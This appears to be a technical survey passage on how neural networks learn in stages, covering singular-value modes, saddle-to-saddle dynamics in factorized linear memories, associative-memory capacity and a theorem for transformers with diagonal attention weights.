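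In a general model of hierarchical data, each property passes down a family tree and occasionally flips between present and absent. Broader distinctions have larger singular values, and the time needed to learn a level of the tree grows roughly with the square root of the number of branches there. Distinctions at the same level have equal singular values, so with eight items on a binary tree, the last level adds four modes at once. The number of stages therefore follows the depth of the tree more closely than it follows the rank.

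The broad-first order depends on this similarity structure. If the groups inside a category are near opposites, the finer distinction can have the larger singular value, and the network then learns it first. Saxe and colleagues suggest this is one reason people often learn "bird" before "animal".

A category must also be large enough to form a mode, a cut-off that frequency alone would not predict. In a table of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties filled mostly with random entries, a category of 40 items and 40 properties is just large enough when its signal-to-noise ratio is 1. In the limit of large tables, a category below the threshold does not appear in the leading singular directions, which consist of noise.

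### The starting gradient under cross-entropy

Language models minimize cross-entropy, which changes the matrix that drives the early growth. For a memory W with N possible answers, Kim, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory*, write the negative gradient as

G = Σ pᵢ (uᵢ − Σⱼ P(j | i) uⱼ) eᵢᵀ

where P(j | i) is the probability that the model assigns to answer j for input i. At W = 0 all answers are equally probable. The inner sum is then the plain average ū of all the answer vectors, and

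G = Σ pᵢ (uᵢ − ū) eᵢᵀ

G is the correlation matrix C with the average answer subtracted. While the factors are near zero, they obey the same equations as before, with G in place of C. The probabilities change during training, so G determines only the initial order. Bietti and colleagues showed that gradient descent on this loss always produces the initial matrix plus a weighted sum of outer products uⱼeᵢᵀ. The sum includes terms for wrong answers, which typically get negative weights.

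For N equally frequent one-to-one pairs with orthonormal vectors, G has N − 1 singular values equal to 1/N. The last singular value is zero because adding the same amount to every score changes no probability. The other N − 1 modes therefore all grow at the same rate, not in successive stages. With three capitals, G is one third of the earlier rank-2 matrix with scores of 2/3 and −1/3, and the memory can go from no facts to three in one stage that raises its rank by two.

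Random initial values spread the modes out slightly in time. If two modes' initial strengths differ by a factor of ten, their half-times differ by ln(10)/(2s), about half the time each takes to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. Scaling down the initial values delays both modes equally, so this gap stays the same.

The number of possible answers also affects the modes of G. If the five-input example has only the two answers u and u′, subtracting their average leaves G with a single mode, because the difference between the two scores determines every answer. All five associations then grow from that mode. If there are 1,000 possible answers, most of them unused, the average is close to zero and the mode strengths are 0.3998 and 0.1999, almost the same as under squared error.

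### Correlated embeddings

So far the input vectors have been orthonormal. Correlated inputs can produce two stages even when the facts are equally frequent. Suppose the vectors for France and Belgium have an inner product of 0.6, the two questions are equally frequent, and the answers Paris and Brussels remain orthonormal. Under squared error, C has a mode of strength 0.63 for what the inputs have in common and one of strength 0.32 for their difference. Starting from a strength of 0.000001, the memory's corresponding modes reach half their final size at times 10.7 and 22.6. Between the two rises, Paris and Brussels each score one half for either input.

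A merged memory shows the same order here, with half-times of 0.9 and 3.5, because the inputs vary more along their common direction. The effect grows with the number of inputs. If 100 inputs have pairwise inner products of 0.1, the common mode is 3.5 times as strong as each of the other 99. The memory first returns the average of all the answers for every input, then learns the individual facts together.

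Saxe and colleagues found that correlated inputs can speed up or slow down learning, depending on how much the inputs vary along the directions relevant to the task. Their supplement gives a learning time of about 1/(sλ), where λ is the variance of the inputs along the mode. However, the paper's equations for the weights reduce to da/dt = 2a(s − λa), which implies a time of about 1/s, without the factor λ. The variance still affects the learning time through s, and it also affects the final strength, s/λ.

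*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) supports the view that inputs and answers jointly determine the order. It gives an exact solution for a two-layer linear network whose examples combine two binary concepts, such as shape and colour. Near the start of training, each mode of the hidden layer grows at a rate proportional to its strength in the inputs times its strength in the targets. The strength of the same mode in C is the square root of that product, so both models predict the same order. The timing differs because Yang and colleagues assume that the second matrix is always optimal for the current first one.

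Random embeddings are not orthogonal either, and their small overlaps matter most for rare facts. Suppose a merged memory takes one gradient step from zero. The right answer to question i, which has frequency pᵢ, then scores about pᵢ, while the most common answer, with frequency p₁, scores about p₁/√d because the two inputs overlap. If pᵢ is well below p₁/√d, the most common answer scores higher and the memory gets the question wrong. Kim and colleagues proved that when the i-th most common item has frequency proportional to i^(−b), with b > 1, one step recovers only about d^(1/(2b)) items. With b = 1.5 and d = 1,000, that is about ten items, up to logarithmic factors.

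*Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) examines the first few gradient steps of a one-layer transformer that must find a marked token and recall its partner. Learning succeeds when the signal in the gradient exceeds both the noise and a bias that arises because the average token vector is not zero. A smaller embedding dimension lets the model store more associations per parameter, but it increases both the noise and the bias, so the model needs more training examples. The proof covers three steps of a model with merged matrices, so it shows what interferes with early learning but does not establish the order in which a factorized memory stores later associations.

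### How many stages are visible

With frequencies proportional to 1/k^1.6, a memory learned about five facts one by one before their rises overlapped. A similar limit holds for modes whose strengths follow any power law, sₖ = s₁k^(−κ), if all of them have the same initial and final sizes. The solved model gives three quantities:

- The half-time of mode k is k^κ · ln(1/a₀)/(2s₁).
- The gap to the next half-time is about κk^(κ−1) · ln(1/a₀)/(2s₁).
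- The rise from 10 to 90 per cent takes k^κ · 4.4/(2s₁).

The gap exceeds the rise time only while

k < κ · ln(1/a₀)/4.4

Beyond that point, each mode is still rising when the next one starts to rise. The strongest mode's strength s₁ cancels out, so more data of the same kind or a larger learning rate does not add visible stages. The table gives the limit for several cases.

| Exponent κ | a₀ = 0.01 | a₀ = 0.000001 | a₀ = 10⁻¹² |
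|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 6.3 | 12.6 |

With κ = 1 and a₀ = 0.000001, roughly three stages are distinct. A hundred distinct stages would require an a₀ of about 10⁻¹⁹¹. These figures are calculated from the solved model, with aligned factors and squared error, and were not measured in a transformer. Groups of equal modes, as in the hierarchical data, could leave wider gaps than a power law does.

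### Why rank does not count stored pairs

The four associations above fit in one unit of rank because they share an answer. Associations with different answers can also share rank if recall only requires the right answer to score highest.

If N inputs are equally spaced around a unit circle and each answer is at the same angle as its input, the two-dimensional identity matrix, which has rank 2, can serve as the memory. An answer's score is the cosine of the angle between it and the input, so the right answer always scores highest. Its margin over the nearest neighbours is 1 − cos(2π/N), which is 0.19 for ten pairs, 0.002 for a hundred and 0.00002 for a thousand. With a hundred pairs, the matrix must be about 350 times larger to make the right answer even twice as probable as a neighbour.

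With orthonormal inputs and answers, a memory can have any table of scores, including this rank-2 table of cosines, so the vectors need not lie on a circle. When the facts are equally frequent, multiplying the table by 2/N gives one of the best rank-2 approximations under squared error. Its loss equals that of a memory that stores two facts perfectly and none of the others. For N = 3, the scaled table is the earlier matrix of 2/3 and −1/3. Rank and squared error therefore don't determine whether such a memory recalls two pairs or a hundred.

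In a less favourable arrangement, an answer vector at the centre of the circle would score zero for every input and could never win. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) finds such answers uncommon in real models, as its title indicates.

Random vectors allow a more realistic count. In *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) sharpened the capacity bound of Nichani and colleagues into an exact threshold for large d. Some d-by-d matrix recalls all n pairs if d² exceeds 2n ln n, and none does if d² is smaller. The logarithm appears because the score of each right answer must exceed the largest of n − 1 wrong-answer scores. For d = 1,024, the formula gives about 48,600 pairs, or 47 per unit of rank.

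Restricting the inner width reduces capacity only slightly at first. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, calculated the largest value of n ln n/d² for a product of two matrices. It is 0.50 at full width, 0.46 at half width and 0.31 at a quarter. For d = 1,024 these values correspond to about 48,600, 45,000 and 31,400 pairs, so the second half of the available rank adds only about 8 per cent. They proved the thresholds for a variant in which each input has its own set of competing answers. They also proved that a memory can reach the same capacities in the original problem, but whether a narrow memory could exceed them remains open. Like the circle, their best solutions give each right answer a score just above its strongest competitor's.

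These capacities are the most pairs that any matrix of a given rank can recall, whether or not training finds that matrix. Giorlandino and colleagues found similar limits when they trained factorized memories with Adam, but a memory that starts near zero and stops training after a few stages may recall far fewer pairs than its rank permits.

### What a narrow memory leaves out

A memory with too small an inner width keeps only its strongest modes, at least when the inputs vary equally in all directions. Losing a mode can blur many facts without erasing any one of them. With an inner width of 2, for example, the memory of animals and plants keeps only the common mode and the broad distinction. It permanently gives the canary and the salmon the same value of one half for flying, a mistake that a wide enough memory makes only temporarily during training.

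With unequal input variances, the modes stored first may not be the ones that survive. In the example with a single fact of frequency 0.4 and a group of four at 0.15 each, a memory of inner width 1 first stores the single fact almost completely. This is a saddle, because storing the group would lower the loss further. The one inner direction then turns towards the group, at an initial rate of only 0.05, and the memory gradually loses the single fact, even though it is the most frequent in the data. The memory ends up storing the four grouped associations, with a loss of 0.2.

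## When learning pauses near saddles, and when it does not

The exact solution for the capitals memory assumes that the factors are already aligned with the modes of the data. Ordinary training starts from random factors, which are not aligned this way. They are not exactly balanced either, as *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) points out for Gaussian weights. Existing theorems for random starts cover the first stage in much more depth than later ones, and they also identify starts from which the pauses disappear.

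### The first stage from a random start

Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, studied products of the form UUᵀ, in which one matrix serves as both factors. This form also covers the factorized memory AB. If U is A stacked on top of Bᵀ, then AB is the upper right block of UUᵀ, and the loss can be chosen to depend only on that block. The loss can be any smooth convex function of the product, including squared error and cross-entropy.

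Near zero, the strongest mode grows faster than the others. Proving that this lead survives once the product is large enough to change the gradient is harder. Li and colleagues proved that it does if the strongest mode is strictly stronger than the next and the initialization has some component along that mode. As the initialization shrinks, the product's path converges to a single limiting path, apart from a delay of ln(1/a₀)/(2s₁), where a₀ is the initial strength along the strongest mode and s₁ is that mode's strength in the data. The limiting path never exceeds rank 1.

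Convergence can be slow. The error bound scales as the size of the starting product raised to the power g/(2s₁ + g), where s₁ is the largest strength and g is the gap between it and the second largest. For the capitals, with strengths of 0.5 and 0.3, the power is 1/6, so making the starting product a million times smaller lowers the bound only tenfold.

Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) reached a similar result in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* by following the weights themselves. They start from independent Gaussian weights of scale α, without assuming balance, and allow any number L of matrices in the product. As α goes to zero, the path away from the origin converges to the path of a network with inner width 1, up to a rotation of the inner dimensions. With two or three matrices, this happens with probability 1. With more, the proof guarantees only a probability of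 at least one half, because it cannot rule out that training gets stuck at the origin or at a saddle connected to it.

The time to leave the origin grows as ln(1/α) with two matrices and as α^(−(L−2)) with L > 2 matrices. For α = 0.001, these expressions give about 7 for two matrices, 1,000 for three and a million for four.

Both theorems require a unique strongest mode. Under cross-entropy, N equally frequent facts with orthonormal vectors give a starting gradient with N − 1 equal singular values, so neither theorem applies.

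### Greedy low-rank learning

For the rest of training, Li and colleagues propose that gradient flow behaves like an algorithm they call greedy low-rank learning. The algorithm starts with an inner width of 1 and runs gradient descent until the gradient vanishes. It then adds one inner dimension with tiny weights, pointed in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Unlike the procedure in *One Rank at a Time*, it trains all the weights again after each addition. It stops when no new direction lowers the loss.

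If a rank-1 product already minimizes the loss, gradient flow provably matches the algorithm under mild conditions. As the initial weights shrink toward zero, the endpoint of training approaches that product. Li and colleagues used this result to refute a conjecture that training from very small initial weights always finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. In their counterexample, a 4-by-4 matrix must be completed from six known entries. Training goes to a rank-1 matrix with a nuclear norm of 20,002, although a rank-2 matrix with a norm of 400 fits the known entries equally well.

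If rank 1 is not enough, the flow approaches a rank-1 saddle and must then leave it. Li and colleagues proved that when the inner width is full, the flow from a random start has zero probability of converging to such a saddle, so the pause is temporary. They also proved that if the flow arrives with some component in the direction of fastest escape, it leaves along the path the algorithm would take, but they did not prove that it arrives this way.

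Jacot and colleagues met the same obstacle, so they state the full sequence of saddles as a conjecture. At the origin, random initial weights rule out unlucky directions. By the time training nears the next saddle, the earlier stage has shaped the weights, and they might arrive from a direction that spoils the escape. Jacot and colleagues suggest that adding a little random noise near each saddle would solve this. Products of more than two matrices pose another difficulty because the loss has a different local shape at later saddles than at the origin.

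Small experiments support the missing step. Li and colleagues trained a product of matrices to recover a 20-by-20 matrix of rank 3 from 30 per cent of its entries, using 20 random starts at each initialization scale. As the initial weights got smaller, gradient descent followed the greedy algorithm's path more closely. Jacot and colleagues trained a product of four matrices on a 10-by-10 completion task of rank 3 and saw three plateaus, one for each saddle that training visited.

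More recent work has extended the proofs only to particular settings. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) derives a limit as the initialization shrinks to zero, and shows that this limit keeps only some of the modes and is a strict saddle. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists formal results for linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on specific data. It calls explaining the entire course of training an open problem, especially in deeper networks.

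### How small a general start must be

Min and Vidal (2025), in *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow*, covered every stage of a simpler problem. The task is to fit a symmetric target matrix Y, with no negative eigenvalues, by a product W = UUᵀ. The loss is the squared error over all the entries of Y. Gradient flow then gives

dW/dt = WY + YW − 2W²

This is a matrix Riccati equation, which has a known closed-form solution. The solution holds for any initialization, so the factors need not start out aligned with the target.

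Let the start be a₀ times a fixed invertible matrix, and let σ₁ > σ₂ > … be the nonzero singular values of Y. For a chosen error tolerance τ, the theorem gives one time interval for each rank k, during which W stays within τ of the best rank-k fit to Y. All these intervals exist if a₀ is small enough that

(ln(1/a₀) + ln c) / (ln(1/a₀) + ln C) > σₖ₊₁/σₖ for every k

with c = τ/(16M²) and C = 16σ₁²M²/τ. (The scale a₀ must also be at most c/M.) M is the largest singular value of the fixed matrix or of its inverse, whichever is greater, so it is at least 1 and grows as the start becomes more uneven.

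The left side approaches 1 as a₀ shrinks, so any distinct singular values separate once a₀ is small enough. But the required a₀ is extremely small. For singular values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a tolerance of 0.05 and the most even start possible (M = 1), a₀ must be below about 5 × 10⁻¹². With M = 10, the limit drops to about 5 × 10⁻²². If two neighbouring singular values have a ratio of 0.9, the limit is about 10⁻⁴² even with M = 1.

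These limits are sufficient but not necessary, and they are strict partly because of the proof method. Min and Vidal's corresponding theorem for an aligned start with equal initial strengths requires only a₀ below 5 × 10⁻⁶ in the first of these cases. But both theorems, like the exact solution, require a much smaller a₀ when singular values are close.

The result does not cover a memory W = AB. The loss does not depend on the blocks AAᵀ and BᵀB of the stacked matrix, but the closed-form solution requires it to depend on every entry. Min and Vidal leave this case to future work, noting that any small initialization is close to a balanced one, for which the two problems are related. Their proof also assumes that the inner width is at least as large as the target's dimension, which is not true of attention heads.

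### How large random weights remove the pauses

The product of a factorized memory obeys

dW/dt = AAᵀE + EBᵀB, with E = C − WD

where E is the remaining error, C the input-answer correlation matrix and D the matrix of input frequencies. Suppose the inner width w is much larger than the dimensions of the inputs and answers, and the initial entries are independent with typical size α. Then AAᵀ and BᵀB are both close to wα² times the identity matrix. As long as this holds, W changes at a rate of 2wα²E, which is the equation of a merged memory with a faster clock, so there are no plateaus.

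With an inner width w of 1,000 and α = 0.1, wα² is 10, and the memory learns about 20 times as fast as a merged one while its factors change little relative to their size. With α = 0.001, wα² is 0.001, and the factors must grow a great deal before the product can change much. The two regimes meet near wα² = 1, or α of about 0.03, where the factors start close to the size they need at the end.

Jacot and colleagues made the boundary precise for growing widths by setting α² = w^(−γ). They proved that a wide network starts close to a global minimum and far from every saddle when γ is below 1, and close to a saddle and far from every minimum when γ is above 1. At γ = 1 the two distances are comparable. The examples above correspond to γ = 2/3 and γ = 2. It is again a conjecture that every γ above 1 produces the full saddle-to-saddle sequence.

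In experiments with products of four matrices, as the width grew from 10 to 1,000, the plateaus disappeared when γ was below 1, kept their length when γ was 1, and lengthened when γ was above 1. The initialization also affected what the networks learned. The task was to complete a 30-by-30 matrix of rank 1 from a fifth of its entries. With γ below 1, training ended at matrices of almost full rank, whose errors on the missing entries were about as large as, or larger than, those from guessing zero everywhere. With γ above 1, the error approached zero.

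This boundary doesn't transfer directly to attention heads. Jacot and colleagues let the inner width grow while the input and output dimensions stay fixed, but a head may have an inner width of 128 and 4,096-dimensional inputs. BᵀB then has rank at most 128, so it cannot be close to a multiple of the identity.

### Narrow solutions inside a wide memory

Zhang and colleagues give a more general account of the pauses, which treats a layer as a sum of interchangeable units. In a factorized memory W = Σ aⱼbⱼᵀ, a unit is one inner dimension, consisting of column aⱼ of A and row bⱼᵀ of B. In other networks, a unit is a neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head.

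Suppose a memory with one unit stores France–Paris as well as it can, so its gradient is zero. Adding two units whose weights are all zero leaves the map unchanged. Each factor's gradient is the error times the other factor, so the new weights also have zero gradient. The whole gradient therefore stays zero, although the wider memory has the capacity to lower the loss. Spreading France–Paris over all three units, in any of many proportions, also leaves the map unchanged and the gradient zero. In linear networks, all such points are saddles unless the narrow solution already minimizes the loss. For other architectures, this requires some mild conditions.

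These saddles have paths between them. Every unit obeys the same pair of equations,

daⱼ/dt = Ebⱼ and dbⱼ/dt = Eᵀaⱼ

with the same error matrix E. If one unit starts as a weighted sum of the others, it therefore remains the same weighted sum throughout training. The weights that satisfy such a relation form an invariant manifold, a set that gradient flow never leaves once it is inside. For instance, if all three units of a memory are multiples of one another, the product has rank 1 for as long as training lasts. Within this set, gradient flow can lead from the empty memory to the saddle that stores France. A larger set with two independent units contains a path from there to the saddle that stores France and Japan.

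A random start lies on none of these manifolds, but unequal growth brings it close to one. Starting from size α, the factor components along the strongest mode reach a size of about 1 after a time of ln(1/α)/s₁. The next mode grows at rate s₂, so in that time its components grow by a factor of α^(−s₂/s₁), to a size of about

α^(1 − s₂/s₁)

Zhang and colleagues, who write ε for α, proved this bound for Gaussian initialization. With α = 0.0001, the other components reach 0.01 if s₂/s₁ is 0.5, but about 0.4 if it is 0.9. In the second case, the weights are not close to rank 1 when the loss first drops.

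The bound agrees with the exact solution. In the capitals memory with a₀ = 0.000001, α is about 0.001 and the ratio of Japan's strength to France's is 0.6, so Japan's components should reach 0.063. Squaring this gives Japan a strength of 0.004 in the product, which matches the exact solution when France is halfway.

The results on saddles and manifolds are exact and hold for networks of any depth. The growth bound is proved for a simplified system in which the error matrix keeps its initial value C. For later stages, Zhang and colleagues argue heuristically that the error matrix is again almost constant near each new saddle, now without the modes already learned, and that the race between the remaining modes begins again. It is an open question how close the weights must be to a manifold to reach the saddle on it.

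It is also unsettled in general which saddle comes next. The earlier example of a single fact and a group of four showed that the first saddle on the path need not be the best rank-1 solution.

A test on handwritten digits gave the expected pattern. Zhang and colleagues trained two-layer networks with 1,000 hidden units, one linear and one with ReLU units (which replace negative numbers with zero), to tell pairs of digits apart. For the linear network, the mode strength that governs the second plateau was 3.90 for the digits 0 and 1, but 1.38 for 3 and 5, which are harder to distinguish. The second plateau was longer for 3 and 5. In both networks, a second singular value of the first weight matrix grew during the second drop in the loss, while the third stayed near zero.

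### Separation caused by the data or by the random start

In a factorized memory, the data determine the growth rates, which are the same for every unit. All the units therefore turn towards the strongest mode together, which gives low-rank weights spread over many units.

Other architectures, such as linear attention, separate the units instead. Linear attention omits the softmax that turns attention scores into weights summing to 1. Each head's output contains the product of its key, query and value weights, so near zero a head's relative growth rate rises with its size, as in the equation dv/dt = v². If two units following this equation start at 0.001 and 0.0009, the smaller is still at about 0.009 when the larger reaches 1. Under ordinary exponential growth, it would be at 0.9.

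For Gaussian initialization, Zhang and colleagues derived that when one such unit reaches a size of about 1, the others are still of order α. A few units therefore become active while many stay almost zero, even if the data favour no direction.

They tested the difference in simulations with three modes whose strengths were proportional to 1, 2^(−κ) and 3^(−κ).

| Change | Linear network | Linear attention |
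|---|---|---|
| More units | Almost no effect | Shorter plateaus |
| Smaller κ, so more equal strengths | Shorter plateaus | Shorter plateaus |
| κ = 0, so equal strengths | Only the initial plateau remains | Shorter plateaus remain between drops |

Adding heads shortens the plateaus in linear attention because the largest values in a bigger random sample lie closer together. Adding inner dimensions to a linear network that is already wide enough has no comparable effect. Changing the number of units is therefore a practical way to find out which kind of separation produces the plateaus, at least in models this simple.

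With larger random initial weights, the plateaus were shorter and training did not come as close to the saddles. At intermediate initialization scales, the networks still learned solutions of roughly increasing complexity, but the pauses were much less distinct.

Plateaus can appear even when training doesn't start near zero. Zhang and colleagues gave a linear network large weights of low rank plus a small random perturbation, which put it near an invariant manifold but far from any saddle. The loss fell exponentially from the start, then showed plateaus and S-shaped drops. When the initial rank matched the rank the task required, the loss fell fast without any plateau, and the network still learned a low-rank solution. So a smooth loss curve isn't evidence that the weights stayed close to their random start, as they do in very wide networks with γ below 1.

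### Where the account fails or remains incomplete

A large random initialization whose directions all have similar size is almost never near a low-rank manifold, so networks that start this way generally skip the saddles. If all modes are equally strong, learning pauses only at the start. There are also no later saddles if one unit can already represent every map the architecture allows, as in a linear network with a single output or linear attention with merged key and query matrices.

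Networks of tanh units fail in another way. Near zero, tanh(z) is almost equal to z, so the weights at first grow as they would in a linear network and become nearly rank 1. For larger z, tanh(2z) is no longer close to 2tanh(z). Two units with proportional weights then receive gradients that are not proportional, so the weights need not stay near rank 1. In the simulations, the theory described tanh networks up to the first abrupt drop but could not predict what followed.

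Scaling the input of a ReLU by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor. But for deep ReLU networks, the theorems cover only the escape from the origin. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) analyzed the direction in which the weights can leave the origin fastest. They proved that in that direction, the first singular value of layer ℓ, counted from the input, is larger than the second by a factor of at least order ℓ^(1/4).

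This is a weak form of low rank. Going from layer 1 to layer 16 only doubles ℓ^(1/4). The explicit bound limits the share of a layer's squared weights outside its main direction only for ℓ above 81c², where c is a constant that depends on the data. If c is 1, the bound gives no limit for the first 81 layers.

The early layers can have higher rank. Bantzis and colleagues placed eight points evenly around a circle, gave neighbouring points opposite targets and considered a network with three weight matrices. If all three have rank 1, the best escape speed is about 0.414, but a first matrix of rank 2 raises it to 0.5. In experiments that held the total size of the weights fixed, wider networks found the faster direction more often. The claim that wide networks find the fastest direction in general is a conjecture.

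Bantzis and colleagues also trained a six-layer ReLU network on handwritten digits from small initial weights, and the loss plateaued twice. After the first escape, one singular value dominated in every layer, most clearly in the deeper ones, and a second became prominent towards the end. They conjecture that the bottleneck rank, the smallest number of dimensions through which the network's whole function can pass, grows from stage to stage, rather than the ordinary rank of each matrix. The plateaus were more distinct with six layers than with four, which suggests that smaller initial weights alone may not be enough to separate the stages in a ReLU network.

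Transformers also have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Zhang and colleagues found that four-layer linear and ReLU networks with skip connections still showed saddle-to-saddle dynamics but learned faster. The weights in the skipped layers could stay near zero while the other layers learned, so a network whose connection skipped two layers behaved much like a two-layer network.

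## A theorem for transformers with diagonal weights

Most of the theorems so far concern linear networks or only the first stage of training. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved a result about every stage for a transformer with softmax attention, skip connections and any number of layers, but they require the matrices inside each attention head to be diagonal and make several assumptions about the path that training takes.

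### From matrices to pairs of numbers

A diagonal matrix has nonzero entries only on the line from its top left to its bottom right corner. The product of two diagonal matrices is also diagonal, and each of its diagonal entries is the product of the two corresponding entries. An attention head uses its four matrices only through the key-query and output-value products, so with diagonal matrices it depends only on products of pairs of numbers. If the running vector has d entries, each head has 2d of these products.

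Put all the key and value weights of the network into one long vector u, and the matching query and output weights into a vector v. The network then has the form

f(x) = h(x; u ⊙ v)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The function h contains everything else, including the softmax, the skip connections and the MLP blocks, whose weights stay fixed during training. With L layers of H heads each, u and v have 2dHL entries. The proof uses no other property of attention, so it covers any network of this form with a smooth h.

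A coordinate is one pair of weights, uᵢ and vᵢ. The rank of a diagonal matrix is the number of its nonzero entries, so each coordinate that grows from near zero adds one to the rank of one product in one head. The aligned capitals memory is a special case in which uᵢ and vᵢ both equal √aᵢ.

### Growth near a stationary point

Let gᵢ be the rate at which the loss falls as the product uᵢvᵢ increases. It generally depends on all the other coordinates. Gradient flow gives

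duᵢ/dt = vᵢgᵢ and dvᵢ/dt = uᵢgᵢ

The conservation law of the two-matrix memory holds for each coordinate separately: uᵢ² − vᵢ² stays constant, because both squares change at the rate 2uᵢvᵢgᵢ. Adding and subtracting the two equations gives

d(uᵢ + vᵢ)/dt = gᵢ(uᵢ + vᵢ) and d(uᵢ − vᵢ)/dt = −gᵢ(uᵢ − vᵢ)

Near a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, gᵢ is almost constant. If gᵢ is positive, the sum grows as e^(gᵢt) and the difference shrinks, so the two weights become equal and their product is positive. If gᵢ is negative, the difference grows and the product is negative. Following the sum is enough, because the conservation law then determines both weights.

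### A clock for each coordinate

All the weights start at a size of about α, and the theorem describes the limit as α goes to zero. Like Gidel and colleagues, Boix-Adserà and colleagues divide time by ln(1/α). They also track the size of each sum uᵢ + vᵢ on a logarithmic scale, writing it as α to the power bᵢ. The exponent bᵢ starts at 1 and falls at the rate gᵢ in rescaled time, and the sum reaches order-one size when bᵢ reaches 0. If gᵢ is negative, bᵢ rises instead, and the difference uᵢ − vᵢ reaches order-one size when bᵢ reaches 2.

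Their algorithm predicts the whole course of training by repeating four steps:

1. For each coordinate, compute the time left on its clock. This is bᵢ/gᵢ if gᵢ is positive, (2 − bᵢ)/|gᵢ| if it is negative, and infinite if it is zero.
2. Activate the coordinate with the least time left.
3. Run gradient flow on the active coordinates alone until they settle at a new stationary point.
4. Advance every clock by the time that has passed, then recompute the growth rates at the new point.

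Step 3 takes a fixed amount of ordinary time, which is negligible compared with a wait proportional to ln(1/α). The other clocks therefore barely advance while the active coordinates settle.

By the theorem, as α shrinks, the weights at any rescaled time between two activations converge to the stationary point that this algorithm gives for that stage. Each plateau lasts on the order of ln(1/α) in unrescaled time, and each stage adds at most one active coordinate. For the capitals, the activation times equal the jump times that Gidel and colleagues derived.

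### When the order changes

In the capitals memory, storing one fact does not change the growth rates of the others, so the initial rates determine the order in which the facts are stored. In general, however, one stored association can make another partly redundant.

Suppose a memory must predict from three cues whether a text is about Paris. The cues "Eiffel" and "tower" usually occur together, and "Seine" occurs independently of both. The score for Paris is the sum of the cues, each weighted by uᵢvᵢ, and the initial growth rates are 1.0 for "Eiffel", 0.8 for "tower" and 0.5 for "Seine". If each cue has variance 1 and the first two have a correlation of 0.7, then storing "Eiffel" under squared error cuts the growth rate of "tower" from 0.8 to 0.1. The table shows the three coordinates just after each activation.

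| Rescaled time | Active cues | Growth rates | Clocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 | Eiffel | 0, 0.1, 0.5 | 0, 0.2, 0.5 |
| 2 | Eiffel, Seine | 0, 0.1, 0 | 0, 0.1, 0 |
| 3 | All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Without the overlap, "tower" would have activated at time 1.25. Instead, it activates 2 time units after "Eiffel", while "Seine" activates only 1 unit after "Eiffel". With "Eiffel" already active, adding "tower" as the last cue lowers the loss by only 0.01, whereas "tower" on its own would have lowered it by 0.32.

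The clocks also keep their earlier progress. If storing "Eiffel" had cut the rate of "tower" to 0.3, "tower" would have needed only 0.67 units and activated before "Seine", even though "Seine" grows faster at that point. A rule that always follows the steepest descent direction from the current saddle would have picked "Seine". *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2023) shows more generally that this rule matches orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard procedure for choosing one feature at a time, and that gradient flow can take a different path.

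The change of order is visible only if the initial weights are very small. When "Eiffel" activates, the strength of "tower" is roughly α to the power 0.4. For α = 0.001 that is 0.06, almost a third of its final strength of 0.2, so "tower" is already partly learned. For α = 10⁻¹⁰ it is 0.0001.

Active coordinates can also disappear, which is one reason the theorem says "at most one". In a two-coordinate example by Pesme and Flammarion, the products go from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0), then to (0, 1.6) and finally to (−0.2, 2), so the three stages have one, one and two active coordinates. The first product must end up negative, but the conservation law prevents it from changing sign while its factors are large. Both factors first shrink back to about the size of α, and the clock then has to run from 0 to 2.

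### Ties between coordinates

The theorem requires a unique next coordinate at every stage. Facts of equal frequency violate this condition, and so does any layer with more than one head.

When all the attention weights are zero, every head in a layer spreads its attention evenly over the text. Increasing a given entry of the output-value matrix then has the same effect on the loss in each head, so the corresponding coordinates have exactly equal growth rates. A key-query coordinate cannot activate first, because changing a head's attention has no effect while its output is zero. Random differences between the heads don't break the tie, because they only multiply each starting weight by a constant, which has no effect on the clocks as α goes to zero.

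The assumption therefore fails at the first stage of any diagonal transformer with several heads per layer. Boix-Adserà and colleagues conclude that at most one head gains rank in each stage, but in the first stage the same entry should grow in every head of a layer. This problem does not arise with a single head.

Ties can matter in linear models too. Pesme and Flammarion plot a three-coordinate case in which two coordinates activate at once. Their theorem for linear diagonal networks with squared error allows this because it requires only that the inputs have no exact linear coincidences, which is almost certain for data drawn from a continuous distribution.

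### Strict minima and cross-entropy

A second assumption limits how far the active weights can drift during a plateau. At each stationary point, moving them by a small distance r must raise the loss by at least a constant times r². Gradient flow never raises the loss, so the growing dormant weights must offset any increase caused by this drift. While the dormant weights are smaller than ρ, they can lower the loss by at most a constant times ρ, so the drift stays below a constant times √ρ no matter how long the plateau lasts.

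Cross-entropy breaks this assumption when some setting of the weights gets every training example right. Suppose there are two possible answers and the right one scores higher by z. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−z)), which is 0.31 for z = 1, 0.13 for z = 2 and 0.02 for z = 4. Larger weights always give a lower loss, so the active weights keep growing, though more and more slowly, and never settle at a finite point. A smaller α only gives them more time to grow.

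This problem affects facts with a single right answer more than it affects ordinary text. If "Paris" follows a phrase nine times out of ten and "Lyon" follows it once, the loss is lowest when their scores differ by ln 9, or about 2.2, so the weights can converge to finite values. Boix-Adserà and colleagues suggest that regularization might also restore a finite minimum. A penalty on the squared weights would do so, but it would also make uᵢ² − vᵢ² decay over time, so the proof would have to change.

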